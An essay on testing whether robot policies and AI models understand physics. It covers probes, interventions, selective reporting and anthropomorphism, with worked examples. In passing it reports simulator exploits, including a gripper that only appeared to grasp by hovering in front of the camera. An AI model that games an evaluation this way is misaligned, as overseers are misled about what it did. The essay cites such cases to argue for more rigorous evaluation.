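All these agents learned by trial and error in one simulated world. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AMP1, a program that connects a general-purpose AI model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, to a robot arm without training the model on the tasks. AMP1 gives the model camera images and lets it write code that moves the arm. The model checks the result of each movement before planning the next. AMP1 contains no ready-made routines for grasping, pushing or placing.

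In one episode, the model was instructed to put a mustard bottle in a bowl. It calculated that the gripper would stop 4 centimetres short of the bottle's cap. It then picked up a wooden spoon, used it to tip the bottle towards the arm, gripped the bottle by the cap and laid it across the bowl.

This happened on a real robot, so no simulator artefact can explain it. The robot also succeeded in 104 of 108 real trials across 12 other tasks. But Bagherieh and colleagues chose the spoon episode as an illustration and don't report how often the model finds such a solution. One of the 12 tasks involved a tool, a spatula for pushing cubes into a row. The robot succeeded in all nine trials of that task, but it had been instructed to use the spatula.

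The numbers are better for objects that an ordinary grip can't hold. In the simulated benchmark RoboLab-120, some objects are too wide or too heavy for the gripper. AMP1 with Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 107 of 220 episodes on tasks with these objects. For example, it put one finger through the hole of a bagel, or pinned a pomegranate against a heavier object and scooped it up. The model can therefore improvise fairly often, but the variety is limited because all episodes of a task start from the same scene.

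Bagherieh and colleagues write that tool use suggests an "understanding of geometry and contact". The model could also have recalled the trick from its training data, which presumably includes many descriptions of people reaching for things with sticks. Varying the conditions would help separate the two explanations. If the bottle stands 4 centimetres closer, a model that understands geometry and contact should grasp it directly. If the only spoon is too short, it should look for something else. If the spoon looks normal but has a limp rubber handle, it should stop using the spoon after the first failed push. A model that has only linked distant bottles with spoons would use the spoon every time.

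A heavy drill in the simulated benchmark allows a similar test. After the drill kept slipping from its fingers, the model gripped the handle just below the head, so that the head rested on the fingers and friction mattered less. This looks like a response to weight, but the model may have chosen the grip because drills look heavy. If it was responding to weight, it should keep its ordinary grip on a hollow drill that looks the same, because that drill wouldn't slip.

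### What stated reasoning adds

The model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In the spoon episode, this reasoning mentions the missing 4 centimetres and then the spoon. That makes the model's behaviour easier to investigate than the hide-and-seek agents' behaviour, because researchers have a specific explanation to test. But the written reasoning may not match what determined the action. The model may have chosen the spoon for another reason and then produced a plausible explanation.

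Code is stronger evidence than commentary because the robot runs it. If the model computes the arm's reach and uses the result to choose between grasping and using a tool, changing that result should change the action. Researchers could change the reach-checking function so that it returns that the cap is within range. If the model still picks up the spoon without first trying to grasp the bottle, the calculation probably didn't determine its choice.

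Bagherieh and colleagues searched the code and written reasoning from 1,200 simulated episodes for skills. They report that the model measured a container before placing something in it in 66% of episodes, and this skill appears in the code. Grasping an object by its handle or stem appears in 34% of episodes, but mostly in the reasoning only. The 34% figure shows how often the model wrote about handles, which may differ from how often it used them.

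Predictions made before an action are more useful than explanations given afterwards because the outcome can prove them wrong. In another episode on the real robot, an upside-down bowl on top of a bin was too wide to grip. The model slid a plate against the bin and predicted that the bowl would drop onto the plate if the gripper pushed it off the edge. The bowl did land on the plate. One correct prediction from a selected episode is weak evidence, though, and in two of the four failed real trials, a bowl rolled off the table. A better test would have the model predict, before each push, where every object will end up, and compare its errors with those of a simple guess.

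### What counts as understanding

Even with perfect test results, people would disagree about whether a robot understands physics, because they use the word differently.

Some treat understanding as a matter of degree, measured by competence. On this view, a policy understands pushing better if it can cope with more changes in mass, friction and shape. Researchers can measure this, and it fits the way people judge each other, since somebody can be skilled with a bicycle but not with a yo-yo. Critics reply that a policy could achieve the same breadth by storing enough separate cases. That is possible when training covers everything in the test. But six properties with ten values each give a million combinations, and a policy that trained on a thousand of them and handles the rest must have found some regularity.

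Others reserve the word "understanding" for agents with an explicit causal model, an internal account of how things affect each other that the agent can use for new purposes. Gan and colleagues start from this idea when they describe the mental models people use to plan and experiment. In the successful rook's last two tubes, no single visual feature marked the correct side, so causal knowledge of how food moves would explain the bird's success better than a learned cue would. By contrast, a robot arm might adjust its push to a box's weight but be unable to use that information to choose a box as a doorstop.

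This standard may be too strict, because people catch balls without being able to explain how, and adults fail some trap-tube controls. It may also be too loose, because an agent can have an explicit and accurate model of a false law, such as a contact solver's error. Defenders can also require the model to be true. It is harder to show from behaviour alone that a model exists, and this is a reason to look inside the network, because a large enough set of separate rules could produce the same results in any finite test.

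Engineers need to know under which conditions a policy works, but a list of those conditions covers only the ones somebody has tried. The three arms in the box example have identical records in training, and engineers can predict how each will behave on a rougher table only if they know what it responds to. This is a reason not to drop the word "understanding" and speak only of successful control, as a sceptic would. The sceptic's objection is that "it understands friction" seems to add nothing to the list and may mislead engineers into trusting the policy where nobody has tested it.

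The sceptic can fairly answer that "it tracks resistance" expresses this well enough without mentioning understanding. The sceptic and those who see understanding as a matter of degree then disagree about little more than which words to use. The dispute with those who require a causal model is partly about facts, namely whether broad competence can develop without such a model and whether a particular network contains one.

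## What can be learned from inside the network?

To find out whether a robot arm relies on an estimate of each box's weight or on separate rules, researchers can examine the network's *activations*, the numbers its internal units produce at each step. They can't read any such estimate directly, because a network usually spreads one quantity over many units and uses each unit for several quantities.

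### How to train and score a probe

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to extract one quantity from the activations. To find out whether a walking policy registers the load on its back, they would:

1. run the finished policy in many simulated episodes with different loads, recording the activations and the true load
2. train the probe to predict the load from the activations, without changing the policy
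3. test the probe on new episodes and compare its accuracy with guessing

The simplest probe is a weighted sum:

estimated load = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h values are activations, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the load, but not that the policy uses it. For example, camera images include the colour of every box, so a probe could probably read the colour from the network even if the colour doesn't affect how the arm moves. An inaccurate probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may encode the load in a way that a weighted sum can't extract.

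A larger probe can handle more complicated encodings. But if the activations merely pass on the joint readings, a large probe might learn to calculate the load from them, even though the policy never does.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were studying whether a language network encodes parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same probe on these random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

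| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score equally well on the real labels. But the small neural network learned arbitrary labels almost as well, so its high score is much weaker evidence about the language network.

Random labels are not a perfect control. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the control's assumption that a network's activations can't contain anything that helps with random labels.

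Robot researchers also need to control for shortcuts such as time. If the load always increases halfway through an episode, a probe can score well by detecting how much time has passed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position in a text. Robot researchers could shuffle the loads among recordings from the same point in different episodes. A probe that still beats guessing on the shuffled labels must be using the time.

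### What the OpenAI hand's memory contained

The policy that controlled OpenAI's robot hand has a memory, a set of activations that carries over from one step to the next. The simulator varied the block's size between episodes but never gave the policy this size. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* reports that after 5 seconds of simulated handling, OpenAI could predict from the memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

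The later study, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, tracked this information over time. OpenAI trained probes on the network's memory at four moments, from 0.08 to 9.6 seconds into the episode. At the start, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the object, their accuracy in predicting its size rose to over 80%.

OpenAI also trained a probe to choose among eight size ranges. Guessing leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. In under 5 seconds, the probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits, which is like narrowing eight equally likely ranges to about four, and then levelled off. OpenAI takes this to mean that the policy stores only as much as it needs.

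The probe's poor accuracy at the start is a useful control, because it shows that the probe can't predict the size until the hand has handled the object. But the memory also reflects the current finger positions, and fingers around a large block are further apart. Training the same probe on finger positions alone would show how much the memory adds.

Across four block-turning policies, accuracy also rose with the variety of the training simulations, from 68% for the narrowest range of conditions to 83% for the widest. This fits the idea that a policy learns to track what varies. However, training time rose too, from 0.64 to 13.76 days across the first three policies, so variety may not be the only cause.

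Probes for the cube's mass reached only 50–60% accuracy. The block-turning policy stored more information about mass than the Rubik's cube policy did. OpenAI suggests, but did not test, that this may be because the block-turning policy tosses the block, while the other turns the cube more deliberately.

### Erasing the memory

OpenAI tested whether the memory matters. On the real hand, policies without memory reached a median of 3 or 3.5 orientations in a row, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. In a simulation without randomised physics, policies with and without memory learned equally well. Memory therefore seems to help mainly when the policy has to identify the physics it is operating under.

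In another experiment, OpenAI erased the policy's memory while it was turning over a Rubik's cube with a simulated hand. The policy normally took about 5.6 seconds for the first turn of an episode and eventually needed only 4. After the erasure, the next turn again took much longer, and then the policy recovered. The cube and the hand had not changed, so the delay must have come from the lost information.

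When the team instead changed the physics and kept the policy's memory, the policy also slowed down, and it failed more often than when its memory was erased. This would be expected if the policy was acting on outdated estimates.

These results are good evidence that the policy uses its memory, but they don't show that it uses the block's size. Erasing the memory removes everything in it, including any record of the hand's recent movements. A more specific test would be to increase only the stored size and check whether the fingers open wider.

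### Estimating load and friction from half a second of walking

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) built an estimate of the physics into a four-legged robot's controller. In the simulator, 17 numbers describe the conditions: three for the load's mass and position, twelve for the strength of the motors, one for friction and one for the height of the ground. An *encoder* network compresses them into eight numbers, which the walking policy receives along with the robot's sensor readings. The encoder and the policy train together, so the eight numbers come to contain the information about the conditions that helps the robot walk.

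Nobody can supply the 17 numbers on a real robot, so the team trained an *adaptation module* to estimate the eight compressed numbers from the last half second of sensor readings and motor commands. This can work because a leg that slips or carries a heavy load doesn't move as the policy commanded.

The researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet, covered the robot's feet in plastic and let it walk across. It succeeded in 90% of runs. In the run they plot, two of the eight numbers shifted when the robot began to slip and stayed shifted as it kept walking over the oil. The torque at the knee settled slightly higher than before.

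They also compared versions of the controller in simulation.

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Receives the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Receives the module's estimate of the eight numbers | 73.5% |
| Trained to cope with all conditions without an estimate | 62.4% |
| Receives estimates of the original physical values | 56.5% |
| Trained with the eight numbers, but with the module switched off | 52.1% |

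Switching off the module lowered success by 21 percentage points, so the policy uses the estimate, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the estimate matters. Researchers could find out more by recording the eight numbers on the oily sheet and feeding them to the policy on a dry floor. If the knee torque rose as it did on the oil, the policy would be responding to the estimate and not just to the slipping.

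Kumar and colleagues write that the eight numbers don't need to be correct in a "ground truth" sense, as long as they lead to the right action. For example, a heavy load and weak motors may both make the legs sag, and one of the numbers could represent both. A probe might then predict load poorly even though the robot carries loads well. This robot would have physical understanding in the modest, testable sense, but not a causal model that separates load from motor strength.

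A separate estimate of the load can still help. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) compares policies for a robot that walks along an 8-centimetre-wide beam with an 8-kilogram load. The policy with neither an explicit load estimate nor a compressed description succeeded in 41.7% of trials. Adding the estimate raised this to 62.0%, adding the description raised it to 91.7%, and adding both raised it to 95.3%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require an explicit load estimate.

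### Changing one value inside a robot policy

In an *intervention*, researchers change some of the network's activations while it runs and watch what the robot does. They can set a value to zero, hold it at a chosen level, or replace it with a value from another run. If the policy uses the value, its behaviour should change in a predictable way. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the effects depend heavily on where and how strongly researchers intervene, and that a change may also activate other, correlated features.

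In 2025, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* described mechanistic interpretability work in robotics as still relatively scarce. The paper studies policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Researchers have since intervened in several such policies.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few *features* chosen from a large set. They named a feature only if a fact, such as "the gripper closes next", was true nearly every time the feature was active. They then checked each name on episodes they had not used to choose it.

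The team held each of 14 features that stood for movements at a high level while the policy, OpenVLA, controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of them, the arm moved in the named way in 92–100% of steps, up from 0–25%. Random features held at the same strength did not steer the arm. This is strong evidence that the policy produces its movements through these features.

A feature for moving down is closer to a motor command than to an estimate of mass or friction, so it is not evidence that the policy tracks physical causes. The team also named features for situations, such as the gripper being near the bowl, but used interventions to test only the features for upcoming actions. *RoboIRS* (2026) compares successful and failed runs to find a direction in which to change activations. Changing them in that direction can make a policy more successful even if the direction doesn't correspond to any single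 physical quantity.

Researchers also disagree about how general these features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues found that most features were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes, and that fewer than one in 200 features in OpenVLA were general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how the earlier study averaged activations before analysing them, and report that their own features kept their meaning in an unfamiliar task. This matters because a feature that appears only in one familiar scene can't be a general estimate of weight or friction.

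### The model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

A network may also predict motion very accurately without using the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

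The researchers wanted to know whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics or only the shapes of orbits. Ordinary probes can't settle this, because several quantities may be readable from the activations when the model uses only some of them. The team instead examined the model's *inductive bias*, meaning the kind of rule it tends to adopt when it learns a new task from few examples. Their *inductive-bias probe* works as follows:

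1. They choose the *state* that determines a planet's next position under Newton's laws, namely the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They create 100 small datasets. Each contains 100 examples whose answers are a simple function of the state.
3. They train a separate copy of the orbit model on each dataset.
4. They give all the copies the same new orbits and check whether orbits with similar states receive similar answers.

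When there are only a few possible states and the answers are yes or no, two numbers summarise the result:

respecting state = probability of the same answer when two inputs have the same state

distinguishing state = 1 − probability of the same answer when their states differ

A model that always answers "yes" scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so both measures are needed. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the team compared the copies with a reference model that received the true state. The orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

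Vafa and colleagues then trained the orbit model further to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. A program searched for the formula that best fitted these predictions in five random samples. In the resulting formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

| Sample | Recovered law: force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
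| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The search program can find the right law, since it recovered Newton's in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that received the true state. But it will fit some formula even to erratic predictions, and a different sample can easily produce a different one, so the table doesn't show that the network contains five laws. It better supports the conclusion that the model didn't apply Newton's law to the new task.

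The model might still contain something Newtonian that it failed to reuse, much as the hide-and-seek agents may have had building skills that further training couldn't draw on. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a reply to the study, shows that the result also depends on how the model receives its data. In a simplified version of the experiment, transformers given a long history of positions learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Kepler did, while those given only the last two positions learned a Newtonian model. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to calculate its next position from the force but not enough to fit an ellipse. A robot policy given a long record of its own movement might likewise learn to continue a familiar pattern without estimating any force.

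### Testing a policy that turns to the wind

The sail described in *GalilAI* followed fixed commands, so it contained no changing estimate of the wind that researchers could look for. Suppose instead that a simulated robot with no wind sensor has trained in winds from many directions and turns its broad side to each one. It has to infer the wind from how its body moves.

The variable to look for is the wind's direction and speed relative to the body, because these determine the force. In the simplest test, the robot always starts facing forward and the wind comes from anywhere between 60 degrees to the left and 60 degrees to the right. The researchers train a probe on the activations shortly after the wind starts. For a continuous quantity like this, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a suitable score:

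1 − (probe's error / error of the same probe trained on shuffled labels)

With shuffled directions, a probe can do no better than guess straight ahead, which is wrong by 30 degrees on average. If the real probe is wrong by 6 degrees, the score is 0.8.

The probe can give a false positive if the activations are recorded after the robot starts to turn. When the robot is turning left, its body angle is enough to infer that the wind comes from the left, so the probe may be detecting only that angle. The researchers should therefore record the activations before the turn begins, or show that a probe trained on the body angle alone does much worse.

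Next comes an intervention. If the probe is a weighted sum, the smallest change to the activations that makes it read a chosen direction is

new h = h + (chosen direction − current reading) × w / |w|²

where h is the list of activations, w the list of the probe's weights, and |w|² the sum of their squares. The wind stays as it is, and the researchers apply the change at every step, because otherwise new sensor readings may soon restore the original estimate.

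| Intervention | Result for tracking the wind | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| The wind blows from 30° right, and the probe is made to read 30° left | The robot turns left | The robot still turns right |
| The probe is made to read 10°, 20° and 30° left in separate runs | The turn grows with the reading | The turn stays the same |
| The wind changes direction, but the reading stays fixed | The robot keeps facing the old direction | The robot follows the new wind |
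| A random change of the same size replaces the chosen one | The turn hardly changes | The robot turns left just as often |

If the robot passes all four tests, the policy very probably uses an estimate of the wind to turn. A failed test is less conclusive, because the network may also store the wind direction somewhere the intervention didn't reach. If the robot falls over, the result is little evidence either way, since the intervention may have disrupted its balance.

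### An accurate model of a false law

All these methods compare the network with the simulator it trained in, so they can't show that the simulator's physics matches the real world's. OpenAI's simulator varied gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and gravity was one of the quantities the team tried to read from the hand's memory. A reading of 6 could be correct for a simulated episode, even though gravity on Earth is about 9.8.

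A network can also represent false laws of physics. A policy that exploits MuJoCo's error with sheltered panels could contain an exact estimate of the 4.8 newtons that the engine applies to the pair, whereas real air would apply about 2.8. A probe would find the estimate, and interventions would confirm that the policy uses it.

A probe can still help find the error. If researchers can use it to read the policy's predicted force from the network, they can compare that prediction with the force measured on two real panels in a wind tunnel.

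## Why do observers read too much into robot behaviour?

Most people judge a robot's strategy from a short video and the name researchers have given it, without ever seeing a probe or a replay. The video and the name can't show whether the policy tracks a cause or exploits an artefact, but viewers tend to reach a conclusion anyway. They usually credit the robot with too much understanding, though they sometimes dismiss a strategy that would work.

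### Intentions in cardboard shapes

People see intentions even in things without a face or limbs. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They animated the cardboard shapes by moving them a little between exposures.

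They showed the film to 34 students and asked them only to write down what happened. One student described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" at one point. The other 33 described living beings, mostly people, and 19 of the students told a connected story.

Heider and Simmel asked a second group, of 36 students, to treat the shapes as people. Of these, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said the disc entered the rectangle for protection or to get away from the fight. Their agreement doesn't make these descriptions true, because cardboard shapes can't feel aggression or seek protection. The students agreed because they saw the same cues, such as which triangle struck the other more often.

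The film encouraged such stories because its makers had arranged the movements as a fight and a chase. A third group, of 44 students, watched it backwards, which is closer to watching a policy whose movements nobody arranged for an audience. All but two again saw human actions, but their stories varied more. One student saw a prisoner and his would-be killers, and another saw parents arguing over a child. The students had been asked what kind of person each shape was, so we can't tell how many would have seen people without that prompt.

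According to *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026), a common explanation for anthropomorphism is that people know human minds better than any other kind, want to predict what happens around them, and want company. The wish for company may matter little in a robotics laboratory, but a researcher watching an unexplained gait wants to make sense of it. Movement without an outside push is also a strong cue that something is alive, and every motorised robot moves this way.

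### Names that assume the answer

The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term *wishful mnemonic* in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) for a label that assumes what the researcher ought to show. His example is a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". McDermott advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anybody that it carried out some part of understanding.

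Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that the names of tests also lead people to read too much into what programs do. After programs beat human scores on tests such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the tests cover only a narrow version of that skill. Mitchell argues that such wording misleads the public even if experts know it is shorthand, and that it can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. This is plausible, but she supports it with examples rather than an experiment, so it remains unclear how much of the over-reading comes from the names.

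Robotics has many wishful mnemonics, names that suggest human traits a program may not have. The "curiosity" in Causal Curiosity is a score for how cleanly a plan sorts recordings into two groups. The "hiders" in hide-and-seek are agents that gain a point whenever no seeker has them in view.

McDermott's advice works well on the relay-kick. If we call it G0034 instead, we can describe it as a movement in which one finger strikes a block and a second finger strikes the block again if it has slid far enough. That description still supports the claim that the movement separates light blocks from heavy ones, but it no longer suggests that one finger deliberately passes the block to the other.

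### What a selected video leaves out

A video of a striking behaviour shows that it happened once. Suppose a simulated arm flings its tool into the target by chance in 2% of runs. Somebody who watches 100 independent runs has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing this at least once.

| Runs watched | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
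| 50 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 2 |
| 300 | 99.8% | 6 |

Researchers rarely decide beforehand which movements would count as striking, which further raises the chance of seeing one. If any of five movements would count, and each occurs independently in 2% of runs, 20 runs give an 87% chance of seeing at least one.

Researchers who publish such a video should therefore state how many runs they watched, how many contained the behaviour, how they defined it and how they chose the clip. For example, two cases in 100 runs give a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 7%. They should also give the rate for a comparison, such as an untrained policy. If the untrained policy flings the tool just as often, training does not explain the behaviour.

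A "run" can mean a whole training run or a single episode with a finished policy. Suppose researchers train 50 policies, record 20 episodes with each, and count 20 throws of a tool in the 1,000 episodes. If all the throws came from one policy that throws every time, that policy has learned to throw, even if training seldom produces one like it. If 20 policies threw the tool once each, the throws look more like accidents. Nguyen and Choe don't break down their count of throws by training session, so we can't tell whether their tool-using arm's throws came from one policy or many.

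No comparable count exists of how much selective reporting distorts the picture in robotics, but earlier research on apes illustrates the risk. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers tried to teach apes sign language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares this work with research on scheming by AI systems, criticises the ape research for relying on anecdotes and lacking baselines and control conditions. Collaborators accused Patterson, who worked with the gorilla Koko, of picking out anecdotes for the media. Herb Terrace, who was initially enthusiastic, recorded every interaction between the chimpanzee Nim and his trainers and analysed the signs statistically. After he published his negative results, funders withdrew from the field. Keeping complete records took Terrace a great deal of work, but a simulator can save every run automatically.

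Even a video that wasn't hand-picked can mislead if it shows the scene from only one angle. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated gripper that seemed to grasp an object but was only hovering between it and the camera.

### The same code in three kinds of robot

How viewers interpret a robot also depends on its body and the setting. Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026), in *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, studied groups of robots that artists and engineers staged in public performances in Montreal. They tested the group movements in simulation, then ran the same behavioural code on three kinds of robot. They use the term *perceptual gap* for the difference between what a group physically does and what a viewer thinks it is doing.

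| Robot | Description | Usual number on stage | Length of one "Fireworks" cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 2 cm, rolls on a tabletop | 12 | 12.0 s |
| CrazyCogni | 30 cm, flies inside a cage | 4 | 26.9 s |
| Doody | Human-sized, an arm on a wheeled base | 6 | 7.6 s |

In Fireworks, the robots repeatedly draw together and spread apart, switching between the two after a set number of control steps. A cycle took about 158 steps on both the Doodies and the flying CrazyCognies. But the Doodies' controllers ran 21 steps a second and the CrazyCognies' only 5.9, so the CrazyCognies performed the same movement at less than a third of the speed. A viewer could mistake this effect of a slow control loop for hesitation.

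After three performances, 54 viewers (13, 12 and 29 respectively) filled in a questionnaire. Each rated all three kinds of robot on 11 statements, from 0 (strong disagreement) to 6 (strong agreement). The table gives odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio above 1 means viewers tended to rate the Sushis higher.

| Statement about | Sushis compared with CrazyCognies | Sushis compared with Doodies |
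|---|---|---|
| Meaning in the movement | 4.1 (1.9–9.2) | 3.9 (1.7–8.7) |
| Sympathy | 3.4 (1.6–7.5) | 5.9 (2.6–13.6) |
| Comfort in their presence | 2.5 (1.2–5.5) | 4.3 (1.9–9.6) |
| Hostility | 0.15 (0.05–0.42) | 0.11 (0.04–0.30) |

For example, a viewer with a 50% chance of giving the CrazyCognies at least a 4 for meaning would have about an 81% chance of giving the Sushis at least a 4. So the robots that look least like people received the highest ratings for meaning, which fits the experiment with the triangles.

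In their own words, viewers compared the Sushis to ants, cells and schools of fish, and wrote about mutual assistance and shared objectives. The Doodies reminded them of dancers and swans, but also of military figures. At the second performance, some viewers saw the Doodies as dominating the human performers. The Doodies' median hostility rating was 3 that evening, compared with 0 and 1 at the other two performances, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

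The control rules contain nothing that corresponds to helping or dominating. In the circling movement, Pursuit, each robot drives forward at a constant speed, turning one way if it detects another robot ahead and the other way if it doesn't. Viewers who saw coordination were partly right, because the robots signal to each other when they are ready and change movements together. Human operators also chose when to switch movements, and artists added costumes, sound and lighting. Viewers who sensed a threat may have understood the staging correctly but wrongly attributed the threat to the robots.

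The study can't separate these influences. The robots differed in size, shape, noise, staging and movement, and the Sushis performed all twelve movements in the team's library while the other two kinds shared only three. The questionnaire didn't test whether viewers could identify what a group was programmed to do, so the ratings measure how much meaning people saw, not how often they were wrong. One question, about what the robots seemed to communicate, also assumed that they communicated something, much as Heider and Simmel's questions assumed that the moving shapes were persons.

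### Dismissing a strategy because it looks strange

Unfamiliar behaviour can also make people too sceptical. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the program AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver, who led the research, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant and helped AlphaGo win. Dharna and colleagues also mention quantum-optics experiments proposed by an algorithm, which people first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

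These stories come from a collection of surprises, so they can't show how often a strange strategy is sound. Go is also an easier case than robotics, because a computer can apply the real rules of the game exactly. A robot may succeed in simulation because of how the simulator calculates contact between objects.

How a movement looks is a poor guide to whether it exploits the simulator. A pinch between thumb and little finger looks awkward to a person but suited OpenAI's robot hand. Box surfing looks fairly sensible but relies on a force that no walking robot has. Morgan's canon doesn't help here, because it concerns mental faculties and the doubt is about the physics. If engineers wrongly treat a sound movement as an exploit, they may add a penalty that stops the robot from using it.

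### Why functional descriptions are still useful

Researchers could avoid over-reading by never describing what a movement is for, but robots would then be much harder to study. A full episode of the standard humanoid task contains 1,000 commands to each of 17 joints, and nobody can reason about a list of 17,000 torques. "It slides along on its hips" is short and lets a reader make a decent guess about the next few seconds. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight", because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow.

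*Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends this kind of language with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. Taking this stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Trilemma* argues that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who doesn't, but it makes no claim about mental states. It is responding to critics who object that researchers often observe a behaviour, give it a psychological name, and then treat the name as proof of a mental state.

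The defence and the criticism are compatible, because a description can predict well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones. A viewer who sees a seeker drag a box to a ramp might think that it wants to ride the box to the fort, and would correctly predict that it climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. The viewer may also expect the seeker to find another way up if somebody takes the ramp away, but nothing in the video supports that prediction.

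It helps to ask what an interpretation predicts beyond the movement itself.

| Movement | Interpretation | Additional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One finger strikes a block, which slides to a second finger | It passes the block on | It pushes differently when the second finger has moved |
| The robot flips and rolls downwind | It catches the wind | It moves differently when the wind turns |
| A one-legged robot hops | It gauges its own mass | Its later behaviour depends on how the hop went |

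The published relay and the flips in the wind both follow fixed plans, so the additional predictions about them are false. The descriptions are still convenient labels, but they shouldn't lead anyone to expect the robots to adapt.

### Reporting practices that correct these errors

**Reporting results from every seed corrects for selection.** Researchers should train with several random seeds, fix the number beforehand, and report how often the behaviour occurs for each seed, including those where it never does. Someone who keeps training until a behaviour appears will nearly always find it eventually, however rare it is.

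**A neutral description of the movement corrects for loaded names.** It lists which bodies touched, in what order, and how far each one moved. For the arm with the tool, it might read: "The gripper opens 12 centimetres from the object, and the tool travels on and hits it." The interpretation, that the arm throws the tool, is written separately afterwards. In a simulator, researchers can take contacts and distances from the engine's records, so a camera angle doesn't mislead them. The artists and engineers in the study by Imran and colleagues used a similar method to revise their performances. They noted their first impressions, described the movement in observable terms such as short stops and changes of direction, and only then settled on a meaning.

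**Blind raters correct for the researchers' expectations.** The raters watch clips without knowing the hypothesis or which policy produced each clip. Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. If two raters each call 10% of clips throws, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of clips even if they labelled them at random. A measure called *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

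An observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the swarm study, two researchers independently coded the viewers' written answers, which guards against one person's quirks. But they organised the answers by robot, so they probably knew which robot each answer described and could have shared expectations about it.

Blind raters can still all make the same mistake, as the students did with the aggressive triangle. Researchers should therefore mix in clips where the behaviour can't have the supposed function. For example, to check a claim that a robot hops to gauge its mass, they could include hops by a robot whose mass never varied in training. If raters see weighing just as often in those clips, their judgement isn't evidence for the claim.

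**Researchers can guard against explanations made up afterwards by writing down their predictions before a test.** After seeing a result, people can almost always make it seem to fit an interpretation. For example, before moving the receiver in a relay by 10 centimetres, researchers could write that a shift in the release point of more than 4 centimetres in the right direction will count as evidence of a planned hand-over. A shift of less than 2 centimetres will count against it, and anything in between will leave the question open.

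Sceptics should also commit to testable predictions. A sceptic who thinks the hip-sliding humanoid exploits a crude friction rule could predict that newly trained policies will move at most half as fast under a more accurate rule. If the humanoid still slides at nearly its old speed, the sceptic has to drop that explanation, however odd the movement looks.
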